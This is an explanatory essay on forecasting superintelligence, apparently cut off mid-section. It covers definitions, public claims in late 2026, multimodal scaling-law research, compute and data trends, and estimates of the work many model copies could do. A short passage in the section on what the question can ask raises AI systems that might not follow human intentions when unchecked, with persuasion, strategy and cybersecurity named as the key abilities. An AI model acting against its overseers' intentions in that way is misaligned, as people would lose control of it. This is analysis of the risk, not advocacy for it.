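# Forecasting What Superintelligence Would Look Like

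## What superintelligence means and what a forecast of it must specify

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that far exceeds human ability across almost all cognitive tasks. Writers usually place it above artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. They distinguish both from narrow superhuman systems, such as chess engines, which beat every person in one field but are useless outside it. These terms describe levels of ability, not kinds of machine, so two people who both expect superintelligence may be imagining quite different things, such as one enormous model or a million copies of a modest one.

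### Good, Bostrom and the three forms

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on British codebreaking in the Second World War, gave the idea its classic statement in 1965. His "ultraintelligent machine" far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a better one again, and so on. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. (A machine that was superb at machine design and mediocre at law or poetry might start the same process without being ultraintelligent in his sense.)

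Most later writers repeat the definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the wording that *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes, a superintelligence is a mind that "greatly exceeds" humans in cognitive ability across "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom offered this definition tentatively, and it is looser than Good's. "Virtually all" allows exceptions, and "humans" could mean the typical person, the best person or the whole species working together.

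Bostrom then distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. His example is an emulated brain running at ten thousand times the normal rate, which would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon (four years of work would take about three and a half hours). A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so that the whole far outperforms anything that exists now across many general fields. An example would be a laboratory staffed by ten thousand copies of one good scientist, each starting with everything the original had learned. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. Bostrom compared this difference to the gap between people and other animals. Chimpanzees, for example, would not develop number theory no matter how large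 their troop was or how long they lived.

Speed and numbers are the easier forms of superintelligence to reason about because a forecaster can start from a human worker and multiply, which isn't possible for quality. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*, takes as a minimal baseline many AGIs, each better than the top human expert, running at a hundred times human speed. The forms also overlap, because extra speed gives a model time for more reasoning steps, which often let it get right what it would otherwise get wrong.

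### DeepMind's bar

*From AGI to ASI*, a report from a group at Google DeepMind (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026; since revised), defines AGI as a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as one that exceeds large collectives of experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The report's example of such a collective is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, or at least 100,000 person-years in total, with the technology and learning available in 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than this group in less time, perhaps a year or less.

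The 2010 date keeps the standard for human performance fixed, since people with better tools and textbooks can do more. In the extreme case, people could pass any test at ASI level by first building an ASI and then asking it for the answer. Limiting the technology to what existed in 2010 and the time to ten years prevents this.

However, nobody can run this comparison, because no such group of experts has ever existed. Genewein and colleagues mean the best that the group could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best member or through a team of the ideal size. Their bar clearly conveys the scale they have in mind, but testing a system would require a substitute for it, perhaps the record of a whole research field over a decade.

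They also describe a different test, "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does working with a large group of people. The test is attractive because one could try it by adding people and seeing whether the results improve. Genewein and colleagues decline to adopt it for two reasons. First, it sets the bar higher still, possibly much higher, since people may be able to use AI to amplify their own abilities far into the superhuman range and so keep adding something. Second, it could be misread as implying that people would no longer be needed. Even if they could contribute no further thinking to a powerful ASI, somebody would still have to direct it towards results that people find useful and worthwhile.

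### Three open choices

Every one of these definitions depends on three choices: which tasks count, whom the system has to beat, and by how much.

| Definition | Tasks | Opponent | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | All intellectual activities | Any one person, however clever | "Far" |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Virtually all domains of interest | "Humans" | "Greatly" |
| Müller and Bostrom, survey wording | Most professions | Every human | "Greatly" |
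| Keep the Future Human | All domains | Collective human expertise | "Far", in generality, quality, speed or another measure |
| Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all tasks and domains | Tens of thousands of experts for ten years, with 2010 technology | A better result, in perhaps a tenth of the time |

Bostrom's two definitions set different bars. He and Vincent Müller needed plainer words for a survey of researchers than he had used in his book, and "most professions" is much easier to satisfy than "virtually all domains". Definitions of AGI vary too. Keep the Future Human reserves "full" AGI for a system at or above top expert level on essentially all cognitive tasks, which no single human reaches. Genewein and colleagues would put a system at that level well above their AGI and concede that it is arguably already a form of superintelligence.

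A hypothetical system shows how much the choices made in defining superintelligence matter. Suppose it does in a month the mathematics that would take the best living mathematician five years, and it is far better than the best human at every desk job. It also has a robot body, but it loads a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen less reliably than a ten-year-old.

If the task is mathematics and the comparison is with any individual, the system is easily superintelligent, because it is sixty times as fast as the best mathematician. Under the survey wording, the answer depends on how one counts professions. Most job titles on a given list may be desk jobs, while a great many people work in kitchens, on building sites and in hospital wards. Müller and Bostrom later admitted that it might have been better to say whether "most professions" meant most items on a list or the professions that most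 working people do.

The system fails to meet DeepMind's bar, even in mathematics. One copy does 60 person-years of work in a year, while the imagined experts do 100,000. Two thousand copies would do 120,000 and pass, provided that the problem splits into pieces they can work on separately. Hard proofs often do not split this way. Genewein and colleagues allow copies to be counted together, because their definition lets a single ASI consist of millions of instances running in parallel. The result therefore depends on how many copies count as one system, as well as on which humans the system is compared with.

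### The word in use, autumn 2026

Prominent people disagree in this way about real systems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Three days later, Giella (2026) reported in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that the work remained unchecked, and Outlook India described the hypothesis as still unsolved. Elon Musk nevertheless wrote on 22 November that superintelligence had arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), he named no model and gave no specific evidence.

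The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered him the same day, in a post that appears in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). LeCun pointed out that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, though most seventeen-year-olds learn to drive in about twenty hours of practice, and that no robot comes close to what an untrained eight-year-old can do. His objection would still apply if the proof were flawless, because his standard includes physical tasks and the amount of practice a system needs, while Musk's claim rested on a single feat in mathematics.

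Alex Turner, formerly a researcher at Google DeepMind, used "superintelligent" in two senses at one event in October. He said that AI models "are already in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics, although their abilities were "spiky". NDTV reported him as saying that superintelligent AI could be a year to eighteen months away. Both statements can be true if the first is about mathematics and the second is about a much wider set of tasks.

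Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has defined superintelligence as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way", which, read literally, excludes any system that loses to people at anything. His chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", but nobody has said what there would be a thousand times more of. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports that Wang considers a proof of the Riemann hypothesis harder than the work of nearly every other major field, and concludes that a lack of raw intelligence is not what holds the models back elsewhere. This inference holds only if intelligence is a single quantity that a system has or lacks in every field at once, and LeCun's examples are evidence against that.

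In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's heads Sam Altman and Greg Brockman treat superintelligence as still to come and propose limits on how capable it may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not say where the first limit should be. An executive order of 29 September uses the term most loosely, telling US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the new term covers the same systems as the old one, so it involves no comparison with people.

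### Four things "what would it look like?" can ask

Even if everyone agreed on a definition, someone asking what superintelligence would look like could mean its skills, its construction, its behaviour or its effects on the world. An answer about one would leave the others mostly open.

A capability profile describes a system's skills by listing its ability level on each kind of task, compared with a stated human level. This comparison requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test under stated conditions. A profile is jagged, or "spiky" in Turner's term, when it is far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others. Genewein and colleagues tie their own levels to the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, but they still expect the profiles of actual systems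 to be jagged.

Construction means what a superintelligence consists of and how it came about. Genewein and colleagues discuss four routes from AGI to ASI, several of which might run at once: more scale, a new paradigm of AI, large collectives of agents, and AI that improves AI. The result might be many nearly identical sub-agents that share everything they learn, or something closer to a market of very different specialists. Both could have the same capability profile.

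Behaviour is what the system does with its skills, especially when nobody is checking. Turner named persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity as the abilities that matter most in a system that might not reliably follow human intentions. But nobody can tell from even a complete list of abilities whether the system will follow those intentions.

AI's effects on the world depend on many things besides its ability, including its price. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively in their view, that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost roughly 4,000 times less in six years, or about $250,000. Work that only a handful of organisations can now afford would become routine, and office work might change enormously even if no system were more capable than today's best. Great ability can also have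 limited effects. Genewein and colleagues also warn that even an ASI might be unable to cure ageing or restore the climate.

### The parts of a forecast

A forecast assigns a date and a probability to an event. To be checkable, it also needs a resolution criterion, a rule set in advance for judging whether the event happened.

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to some 550 people, most of them AI researchers, and 170 replied. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of it, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The mean for the 50 per cent mark was 2081, later than the median because respondents could pick any year up to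 5000 but none before 2012. A summary of forecasts can therefore shift by decades depending on whether it reports the median or the mean.

For superintelligence, Müller and Bostrom instead fixed the period and asked for the probability. They asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists, then estimate how likely it is that a system will greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years after that. The median estimate was 10 per cent for two years and 75 per cent for thirty. The thirty-year estimate varied by group, from 50 per cent among highly cited AI authors to 90 per cent among people who had attended conferences on AGI.

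The questionnaire contained no resolution criterion. It gave no list of professions, no test and no judge, and one respondent wrote back that they could not say what a "typical human" is. This also affects the question about the following two and thirty years, because both periods start when high-level machine intelligence arrives. People who disagree about whether it has arrived will also disagree about whether those periods have begun.

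Even with a perfect criterion, one outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. If a forecaster gave an event a 10 per cent chance of happening by 2022 and it did not happen, that does not make the forecast wrong. One has to check many of a forecaster's predictions to see whether events given a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten.

Turner's remark that superintelligence could be a year to eighteen months away gives a timeframe but no probability or definition of superintelligence. A complete forecast might give a 30 per cent chance that, by the end of 2028, one AI system working without human help will produce better work than the leading specialist in at least 45 of 50 listed fields. A panel named today would judge the work, and would have to prefer the system's nine times out of ten in each of those fields. The list of fields defines the tasks, the specialist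 is the opponent, and nine times out of ten is the margin. Someone who uses DeepMind's bar could agree that this forecast had come true and still deny that superintelligence had arrived.

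## One general model, scaled up and trained on more kinds of data

The simplest picture of superintelligence is a scaled-up version of today's general models, with more computing power and new modalities. A general model is one trained network that people use for many tasks. Modalities are the kinds of data a model takes in or produces, such as text, images, sound, video, molecular structures and robot movements. If this picture is right, a larger network and more varied data would be enough to get from today's models to ASI, without any new invention.

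### Turning everything into tokens

One network can handle such different data only if they all arrive in one format, usually a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed list. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) also turned images, speech and molecules into tokens. A trained network called an encoder divided each image into a grid and replaced each cell with the closest match from a learned list of 8,192 visual patterns, so each image became 1,024 tokens. Another encoder turned each second of speech into 50 tokens from a list of 2,000 sounds. Molecules needed no encoder because chemists already write them as strings of characters (ethanol is CCO).

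In the standard set-up, the network then takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts it to raise the probability of the one that follows. This can link images and words without explicit instruction about what a picture shows. If a caption follows a photograph of a dog, for example, the photograph makes the word "dog" easier to predict, so the network learns to connect the two.

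The loss is a score for how badly the network predicts, so lower is better. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates the loss to the size of the network and the amount of data. Most researchers use this form:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of training tokens. No model can get below E. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow, and the exponents determine how fast they shrink. If α is 0.3, for example, multiplying the number of parameters by ten halves the middle term.

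In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) tested whether this pattern holds when a model learns from images as well as text. They trained 457 models of up to about 4 billion active parameters. Loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.049, so the trend was almost the same as for GPT-3, OpenAI's text-only model of 2020, whose exponent is −0.048. Models that first passed images through a separate vision network did no better than models in which a single network handled everything from the first layer, and at small sizes they did slightly worse. This favours the single-model picture, though all of these models produced only text.

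### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

In June 2023, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, an essay forecasting what a large model of this kind might be like in 2030. GPT-4 had just surprised many people, he thought, because forecasters tend to start from the best current system and add whatever improvements "feel reasonable", which underestimates progress in a fast-moving field. He proposed extrapolating from a quantity's past rate of change, then adjusting for any reason to expect a slowdown or a speed-up.

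He estimated that the largest training run of 2030 would use 10²⁸ operations, about 33,000 times what GPT-3 used. This is the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between an extrapolation from more than 500 past models (4.7 × 10²⁸) and a forecast from the forecasting site Metaculus (2.3 × 10²⁷). To forecast skills, he looked at how quickly test scores were rising. For example, Google's Minerva model had reached 50 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, up by more than 30 points in a year.

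Based on trends like these, he expected the 2030 model to be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics, and at recalling facts and finding patterns in very large bodies of text. He thought protein engineering and game-playing were also possible if developers trained it on the kind of data used for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaZero, which plays board games. In mathematics, he gave a 50 per cent chance that the model would prove more of five theorems drawn at random from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics* than the median mathematician at the University of California, San Diego, and do it faster.

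He expected the list of modalities to grow because customers would pay for a model that could discuss proteins or engineering designs, and because developers were running out of text. His examples included molecular structures, network traffic, low-level machine code, astronomical images and brain scans. A model trained on such data might understand "stars and genes much better than we do" and still fumble basic physical tasks. He expected robotics to come more slowly, because physical data are expensive to collect and evolution has made people good at moving about. He gave a 40 per cent chance that a general model could assemble a scale-model Ferrari unaided by 2030.

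The date is more than three years away, but there is already evidence on most of this. The entries below on coding, hacking and mathematics come from a list of recent AI achievements in the DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues. Much of that list relies on announcements by the companies that built the systems.

| Expected by 2030 | Record in late 2026 | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coding | Port of a 500,000-line program to another language in under two weeks | Met for speed and volume |
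| Superhuman hacking | Nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel found and confirmed, with draft patches | Met for volume |
| Better than most professional mathematicians at proofs | A proof about the equations of fluid flow; hundreds of manuscripts, many in a form that software can check | Probably met early |
| Superhuman recall of facts | Steinhardt already thought GPT-4 broader than any living person | Probably met in 2023 |
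| Protein engineering | No comparable result from a general model on the list | Open |
| Exotic modalities | Text, images and audio are common; the rest is undocumented | Mostly open |
| Model Ferrari (40 per cent) | Yann LeCun's complaint that no robot comes near an untrained eight-year-old | Open |

Steinhardt's method predicted skills well, and if anything it was too cautious. The Metaculus forecast he cited gave 2028 as the median year for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal score in July 2025. The clearest successes are in tasks where a machine can check the result, such as whether a program runs, an attack gets in, or a formal proof is valid. Partly for this reason, Steinhardt had predicted that success would come first in mathematics.

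The forecast about modalities is much harder to judge because companies treat their training recipes as trade secrets, as Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues complain in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026). An outsider can't tell, for example, whether a leading model has trained on network traffic. The successes in the table are also all in text and code, so they support the forecast about scale but provide little evidence that new kinds of data make a model more capable in general.

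### When one kind of data helps with another

The argument for adding modalities depends on transfer, where learning from one kind of data improves performance on another. The risk is that different kinds of data compete, because they share one network of limited size. Aghajanyan and colleagues gave an early, hopeful account. They ran over 250 experiments, training models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters on seven kinds of data, separately and in selected pairs. Two kinds of data compete if a model trained on both does worse than two separate models trained on the same amount of each, and they are in synergy if it does better.

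In small models, different kinds of data mostly competed. The fitted formula implied that speech and text would stop competing at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a slightly larger model, with 30 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens, and it beat models trained on speech or text alone. For this pair, at least, training on both helped once the model and dataset were large enough.

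Khandelwal and colleagues, who trained 268 models on text, images and audio, found more lasting harm. They fitted a number for how each type of data affected each of the others, positive for help and negative for harm. Images harmed text (−0.56), text harmed images (−0.58), and images harmed audio most (−0.80), while audio made no reliable difference to the other two. In a mixture of a trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, the images cancel the benefit of about 51 billion text tokens.

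They also measured how much of the network is effectively available to each modality. When a modality makes up a tenth of the training data, text performs as if the model had 66 per cent of its parameters, images as if it had 47 per cent, and audio as if it had 19 per cent. Each new modality therefore takes up some of the model's capacity, but a larger model can make up for this, so the finding is a reason to scale up rather than to abandon the single model.

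However, the average for images combines two opposite effects. Khandelwal and colleagues found that text helped with describing pictures (+0.40) but harmed producing them (−0.72).

Other work disagrees about the second half of that. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from Meta and the University of Oxford, reports an experiment that held image data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. Scores rose for understanding pictures and for producing them. The networks differ in a way that might explain the conflict. In the Meta and Oxford models, text and images each have their own feed-forward layers, which do much of the processing. Khandelwal and colleagues used a mixture of experts, a network in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, and found that the modalities were sharing the same ones. Some of the harm may therefore come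 from crowding and disappear with a better design. (The Meta and Oxford result has a catch of its own: the best model trained on five times as many tokens as the worst, so it shows that text is useful for vision but not that text is the best use of the extra computing.)

Whether pictures help with language matters more for superintelligence, because most intellectual work is done in words and symbols. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled test of this in *More Than Seeing*. They trained pairs of models at six sizes, giving both models in each pair the same text in the same order. One model also received the images, while the other received a blank placeholder for each image. The two did almost equally well on pure text, with an average difference in loss of 0.006 per cent. The model trained with images did better on text that accompanied images, and its advantage grew from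 about 3.6 to 8.1 per cent as the amount of computing increased 24-fold.

Wu and colleagues then gave both kinds of model spatial problems described only in words. Among the largest models, the version trained with pictures kept an advantage during training at locating things, navigating and planning sequences of moves. Its gains in geometry and physical common sense were less consistent, and average scores on fifteen general language tests stayed about the same. Training on pictures seems to help a model keep track of where things are, but it seems to help little with tasks such as legal argument.

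Captions may even make a model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on 520 billion tokens of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding raw video left text prediction as good as before or slightly better, while adding captioned images made it worse. They suspect the cause is the wording of the captions, which is unlike normal prose, rather than the images. But mixing in other data made models much better at answering questions about pictures. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion tokens of either text, video or captioned images did better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone.

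Transfer also has a limit that adding more of each kind of data separately can't remove. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) describes a small task in which a model receives images of handwritten digits and recordings of spoken ones. One of its outputs must be the last digit of the sum of a seen digit and a heard digit, so neither digit is useful alone. The model learned this only from paired examples, which present an image and a recording together. Extra unpaired images and recordings improved its other outputs but not the sum. Even with pairs, the model did no better than chance on the sum until it had trained on about 2,900 distinct pairs and seen about 40,000 in total, counting repeats. These are tiny classification models, and the threshold will differ elsewhere, but the same logic applies to other kinds of data. Separate collections of brain scans and psychology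 papers won't teach a model which scan belongs to which symptom.

### Molecules and robots

Steinhardt also suggested that a general model would become superhuman in fields where it received unfamiliar data. Molecules are a promising case in theory. Aghajanyan and colleagues fitted an exponent for model size of 0.37 for molecules and 0.13 for images, so a tenfold increase in parameters divides the corresponding error by 2.3 for molecules but only by 1.35 for images.

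But Aghajanyan and colleagues' model was predicting the next character in a molecule's formula. A perfect predictor would write formulas that look as if they came from the same database, but it might be unable to tell which of them stops an infection. AlphaFold learned from protein sequences paired with laboratory measurements of their shapes, the kind of pairing that Ma and Narayanan found necessary. Its success shows what a purpose-built network can do with the right pairs, but doesn't show that a general model would acquire the skill by reading formulas. Aghajanyan and colleagues also didn't compare their model with chemists.

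The robot evidence is better. Tong and colleagues trained a model to produce a moving robot's next camera view from four frames and an instruction to move. The model planned routes better when ordinary video replaced half of the robot data. With the total fixed at 200 billion tokens, performance levelled off once robot data made up about 1 per cent of the mixture. This is encouraging because robot data are the scarcest kind. However, the task was to plan eight steps towards a view of the goal, and Tong and colleagues compared their models with one another, not with people, who already navigate rooms very well.

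When a modality is introduced during training also matters. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports that models which receive images late in training learn less from them and rely on what they learned from text, an effect it calls "vision laziness". If the same holds for molecules or brain scans, adding them to a finished model will work less well than training a new model on them from the start, which is far more expensive.

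### Ten times a year

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of computing by multiplying three rates. Computing per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, and spending on hardware by a factor of about 2.5 a year over the last decade. Multiplied together, these give yearly growth of 3.75 times, close to the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the computing used for the largest training runs. The third factor is better algorithms, which each year cut the computing needed for a fixed result to about a third. One measure of this is the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

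Multiplying 1.5, 2.5 and 3 gives 11.25, which they round down to 10. This is the yearly growth factor for effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. Steinhardt was cautious on this point too, because his figure for 2030 assumed that raw computing power would grow only about 2.8 times a year, compared with four times a year over the last decade.

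Changes in these factors compound quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite a newer estimate of sixfold yearly gains from algorithms, which would raise total yearly growth to 22.5-fold. If spending stopped growing while the other two trends held, the total would fall to 4.5-fold. After five years, effective compute would have grown almost 6 million times in the first case and about 1,800 times in the second, compared with 100,000 times at their central rate.

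None of these figures measures how much more capable the models would be. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold growth every year produces one step a year, and progress is steady. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows tenfold every year. Genewein and colleagues regard both outcomes as possible, along with everything in between. They note that recent benchmark results suggest faster than steady progress, but this assumes that test scores can be treated as a scale of ability.

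The scaling laws themselves don't settle the matter. With the exponent that Shukor and colleagues found, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. Halving the loss would take about 1.4 million times the compute, or about six years if compute grew tenfold each year. Under their other formula, the loss can't fall below about 1.9, so a model with a loss of 2.5 could never halve it.

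A lower loss also does not translate into a known gain in skill. The paired models of Wu and colleagues had the same loss on text but differed in how well they planned. Averages can też hide sudden changes. The average loss over a whole dataset typically falls smoothly, but Aghajanyan and colleagues describe a training run on speech and text in which learning on speech stalled for about 15,000 steps. In Ma and Narayanan's experiment, a forecaster who watched only the average loss would have had little warning of when the model would learn to add.

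The extra computing also may not go into a bigger model. Companies may instead use it to serve customers, run research experiments or run simulations that produce training data.

### The shortage of data

As a model grows, its training data must grow too, or the last term of the scaling law stops shrinking. Steinhardt relied on a 2022 estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, would run out by 2026, and that ordinary web pages would last beyond 2030. In March 2026, Tong and colleagues still described high-quality text as "approaching exhaustion". Steinhardt calculated that training sets could grow only eightfold by 2030 if the supply of high-quality text were a hard limit.

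The simplest response is to train on the same data again. For text, earlier research found that about four passes over the same data reduced performance only slightly. Khandelwal and colleagues found that repetition helps much less with images, where any amount of it is worth at most one extra pass over fresh data. For audio, the limit is a little under two extra passes. They used mixtures of experts, which may stop benefiting from repeated data sooner than ordinary networks do. Audio is also scarcer than images. A well-known open collection holds a million hours of it, or 144 billion tokens at 40 tokens a second. That is less than a hundredth of the 15 trillion tokens in their example of a large training run.

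In that example, the developer has 15 trillion tokens of text, 1 trillion of images and half a trillion of audio, can train on 15 trillion in total, and cares equally about the three modalities. Under the formula, it should leave more than 5 trillion tokens of text unused and train on the audio about five times, although the model learns very little from most of those repeats.

The second reply, which Steinhardt expected, is to train on new modalities. He put astronomical data at exabytes a day in the near future (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) and genomic data at about a tenth of an exabyte. Video is plentiful too, and Tong and colleagues found that it mixes well with text. But these data can replace text only to the extent that what a model learns from them transfers, and the experiments with images suggest that little transfers to general language ability. Training on telescope images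 might make a model excellent at astronomy without improving its legal reasoning.

A third possibility is for models to produce their own training data. In one method Steinhardt discusses, a model writes 32 chains of reasoning for each problem and developers keep only some. If they keep five on average, each training example takes about 2.8 times as much computing as an ordinary one, which is feasible if computing grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think that data from a model's own activity, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome the data shortage fairly smoothly.

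This works best where attempts can be checked easily, as with a compiler or a proof checker. But someone has to make and test a proposed drug to learn whether it works, and a larger model doesn't shorten the trial.

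## Many copies of one system working together

Computing power that isn't used to build a bigger model can run more copies of an existing one. In Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence, each copy might be only about as capable as a competent professional. The group would be superhuman because of how many copies there are, how fast they run and how well they work together.

### What copies can do that colleagues can't

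Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems over brains, all of which grow with computing power. Having many copies of one system work together depends most on exact copying, which duplicates the system's memory as well as its code. A company can train one specialist system, start as many copies as it has work for, and stop them afterwards without losing anything.

AI systems can read several books in seconds, and with more computing power they can either think faster or follow more lines of thought at once. They can also hold far more in working memory than people can. Because a system doesn't depend on any particular computer, it can move to a better one, possibly while still running.

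The sixth is shared experience. Copies can store and replay whatever any of them has seen or done, and copies with identical parameters can also pool what they learn. Each copy works out how its parameters should change given what it has just seen, a central computer averages these changes, and every copy receives the result. Steinhardt, who credits the argument to the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, thought a million copies could learn this way, each at human speed, which would give them about 2,700 years of experience a day (he rounded it to 2,500). But Genewein and colleagues warn that watching a record of another agent's decisions may not be enough to learn to make them, since the record may not show what caused what.

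Fast communication could also change how organisations are structured. Companies have layers of managers partly because one person can listen to only so many others. An AI chief executive might talk to every employee directly.

### 1.8 million years of work

Developers train a model by running many copies of it in parallel, so when they finish they already have the computers to run many copies. Steinhardt used this to estimate how much work the owner of a large model could get out of it in 2030. He started with GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train and takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations per token to run. The number of operations used in training would be enough to generate about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. He estimated that humans think at 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens, so generating that many tokens is equivalent to some 3,400 years of human thinking.

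His 2030 model uses 33,000 times as much training compute as GPT-3. Under the usual rule for using compute efficiently, a developer increases model size and training data in equal proportion, so each grows by the square root of 33,000, or about 180. Each token then takes 180 times as much compute to produce, and the model's training compute could produce 180 times as many tokens as GPT-3's could.

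| Step | Factor | Years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Spend GPT-3's training budget on running GPT-3 | 9 × 10¹¹ tokens at 500 a minute | 3,400 |
| Raise the budget 33,000-fold | × 180 | 620,000 |
| Correct for GPT-3 having been four times too large for its budget | × 4 | 2.5 million |
| Allow for the shortage of data | × 100 instead of × 180 | 1.8 million |

The last step is a judgement, and Steinhardt considered factors from 8, if good text ran out, to 300, if models wrote much of their own training data. A factor of 100 gives 1.4 million years rather than 1.8 million, but his range is 400,000 to 10 million, and he thought there was only an even chance that the answer fell within it. These years count work around the clock, every day, so 1.8 million of them contain as many hours as nearly eight million people would work in a year at 2,000 hours each.

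He expected each copy to run at five times human speed and concluded that 1.8 million copies could each do a year's work in 2.4 months. This assumes that the owner can do the computation at any rate, but the owner's fixed number of machines limits the rate. If training took 1.2 years, the longest run he considered, the same machines would also need 1.2 years to do the 1.8 million years of work. At any moment they could run 1.5 million copies at human speed, or 300,000 at five times human speed. Finishing in 2.4 months would take six times as many machines.

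The estimate also assumes that a token from the model does as much work as a token of human thought. Steinhardt admitted that models were wordy, and their chains of reasoning have since become much longer. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent training methods help mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs, which makes the best results expensive to produce. If a model needed 100 times as many tokens as a person for the same job, the estimate would fall from 1.8 million years to 18,000. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) partly answers Ord by pointing out that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. There may therefore be few copies of the newest system at first and many a year or two later.

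### Twenty-five times more each year

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) estimates how fast the number of copies could grow. Each year, the computing available for running models grows about 2.5 times, and the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold. If companies used both gains to run more copies, the number of AI workers would grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. In the paper's example, 100,000 AI researchers at the level of human experts would become 62.5 million after two years of such growth, compared with roughly ten million human researchers.

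The tenfold figure comes largely from prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and by March 2025 a better model cost about $0.04. But prices also fall when sellers compete harder and when chips get cheaper, and the 2.5-fold figure already includes cheaper chips. Under the more cautious rates that Genewein and colleagues use, costs fall fourfold and spending grows 2.5-fold each year, so the number of copies grows tenfold a year. After five years, this estimate is lower than the other by a factor of about 100. Even at the lower rate, each copy running today would become ten billion within a decade.

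### A country of geniuses

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of one model. The model would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work by itself for days or weeks on anything a person could do at a computer. The machines that trained it would run the copies, each at ten to a hundred times human speed. The copies could take separate jobs or work together as people do.

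He meant the comparison with a country seriously. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes a statement in which he described "an entirely new state populated by highly intelligent people appearing on the global stage". He expected this possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. In 2023 he had predicted something much more modest in two or three years, a model that could pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation.

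Amodei's "country of geniuses" depends on both the ability of each copy and the number of copies, so the forecast could be wrong about either. The word "country" also implies a variety of thinkers that copying does not provide. A real country's scientists had different teachers and have made different mistakes, while the copies would start out identical, although Amodei allows that some groups might have extra training for particular tasks.

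### The part that copies can't divide

Many jobs contain steps that have to wait for earlier ones. If a fraction s of a job must happen in sequence and n workers can share the rest perfectly, the job goes faster by this factor, a result known as Amdahl's law after the computer designer Gene Amdahl:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{n}}$$

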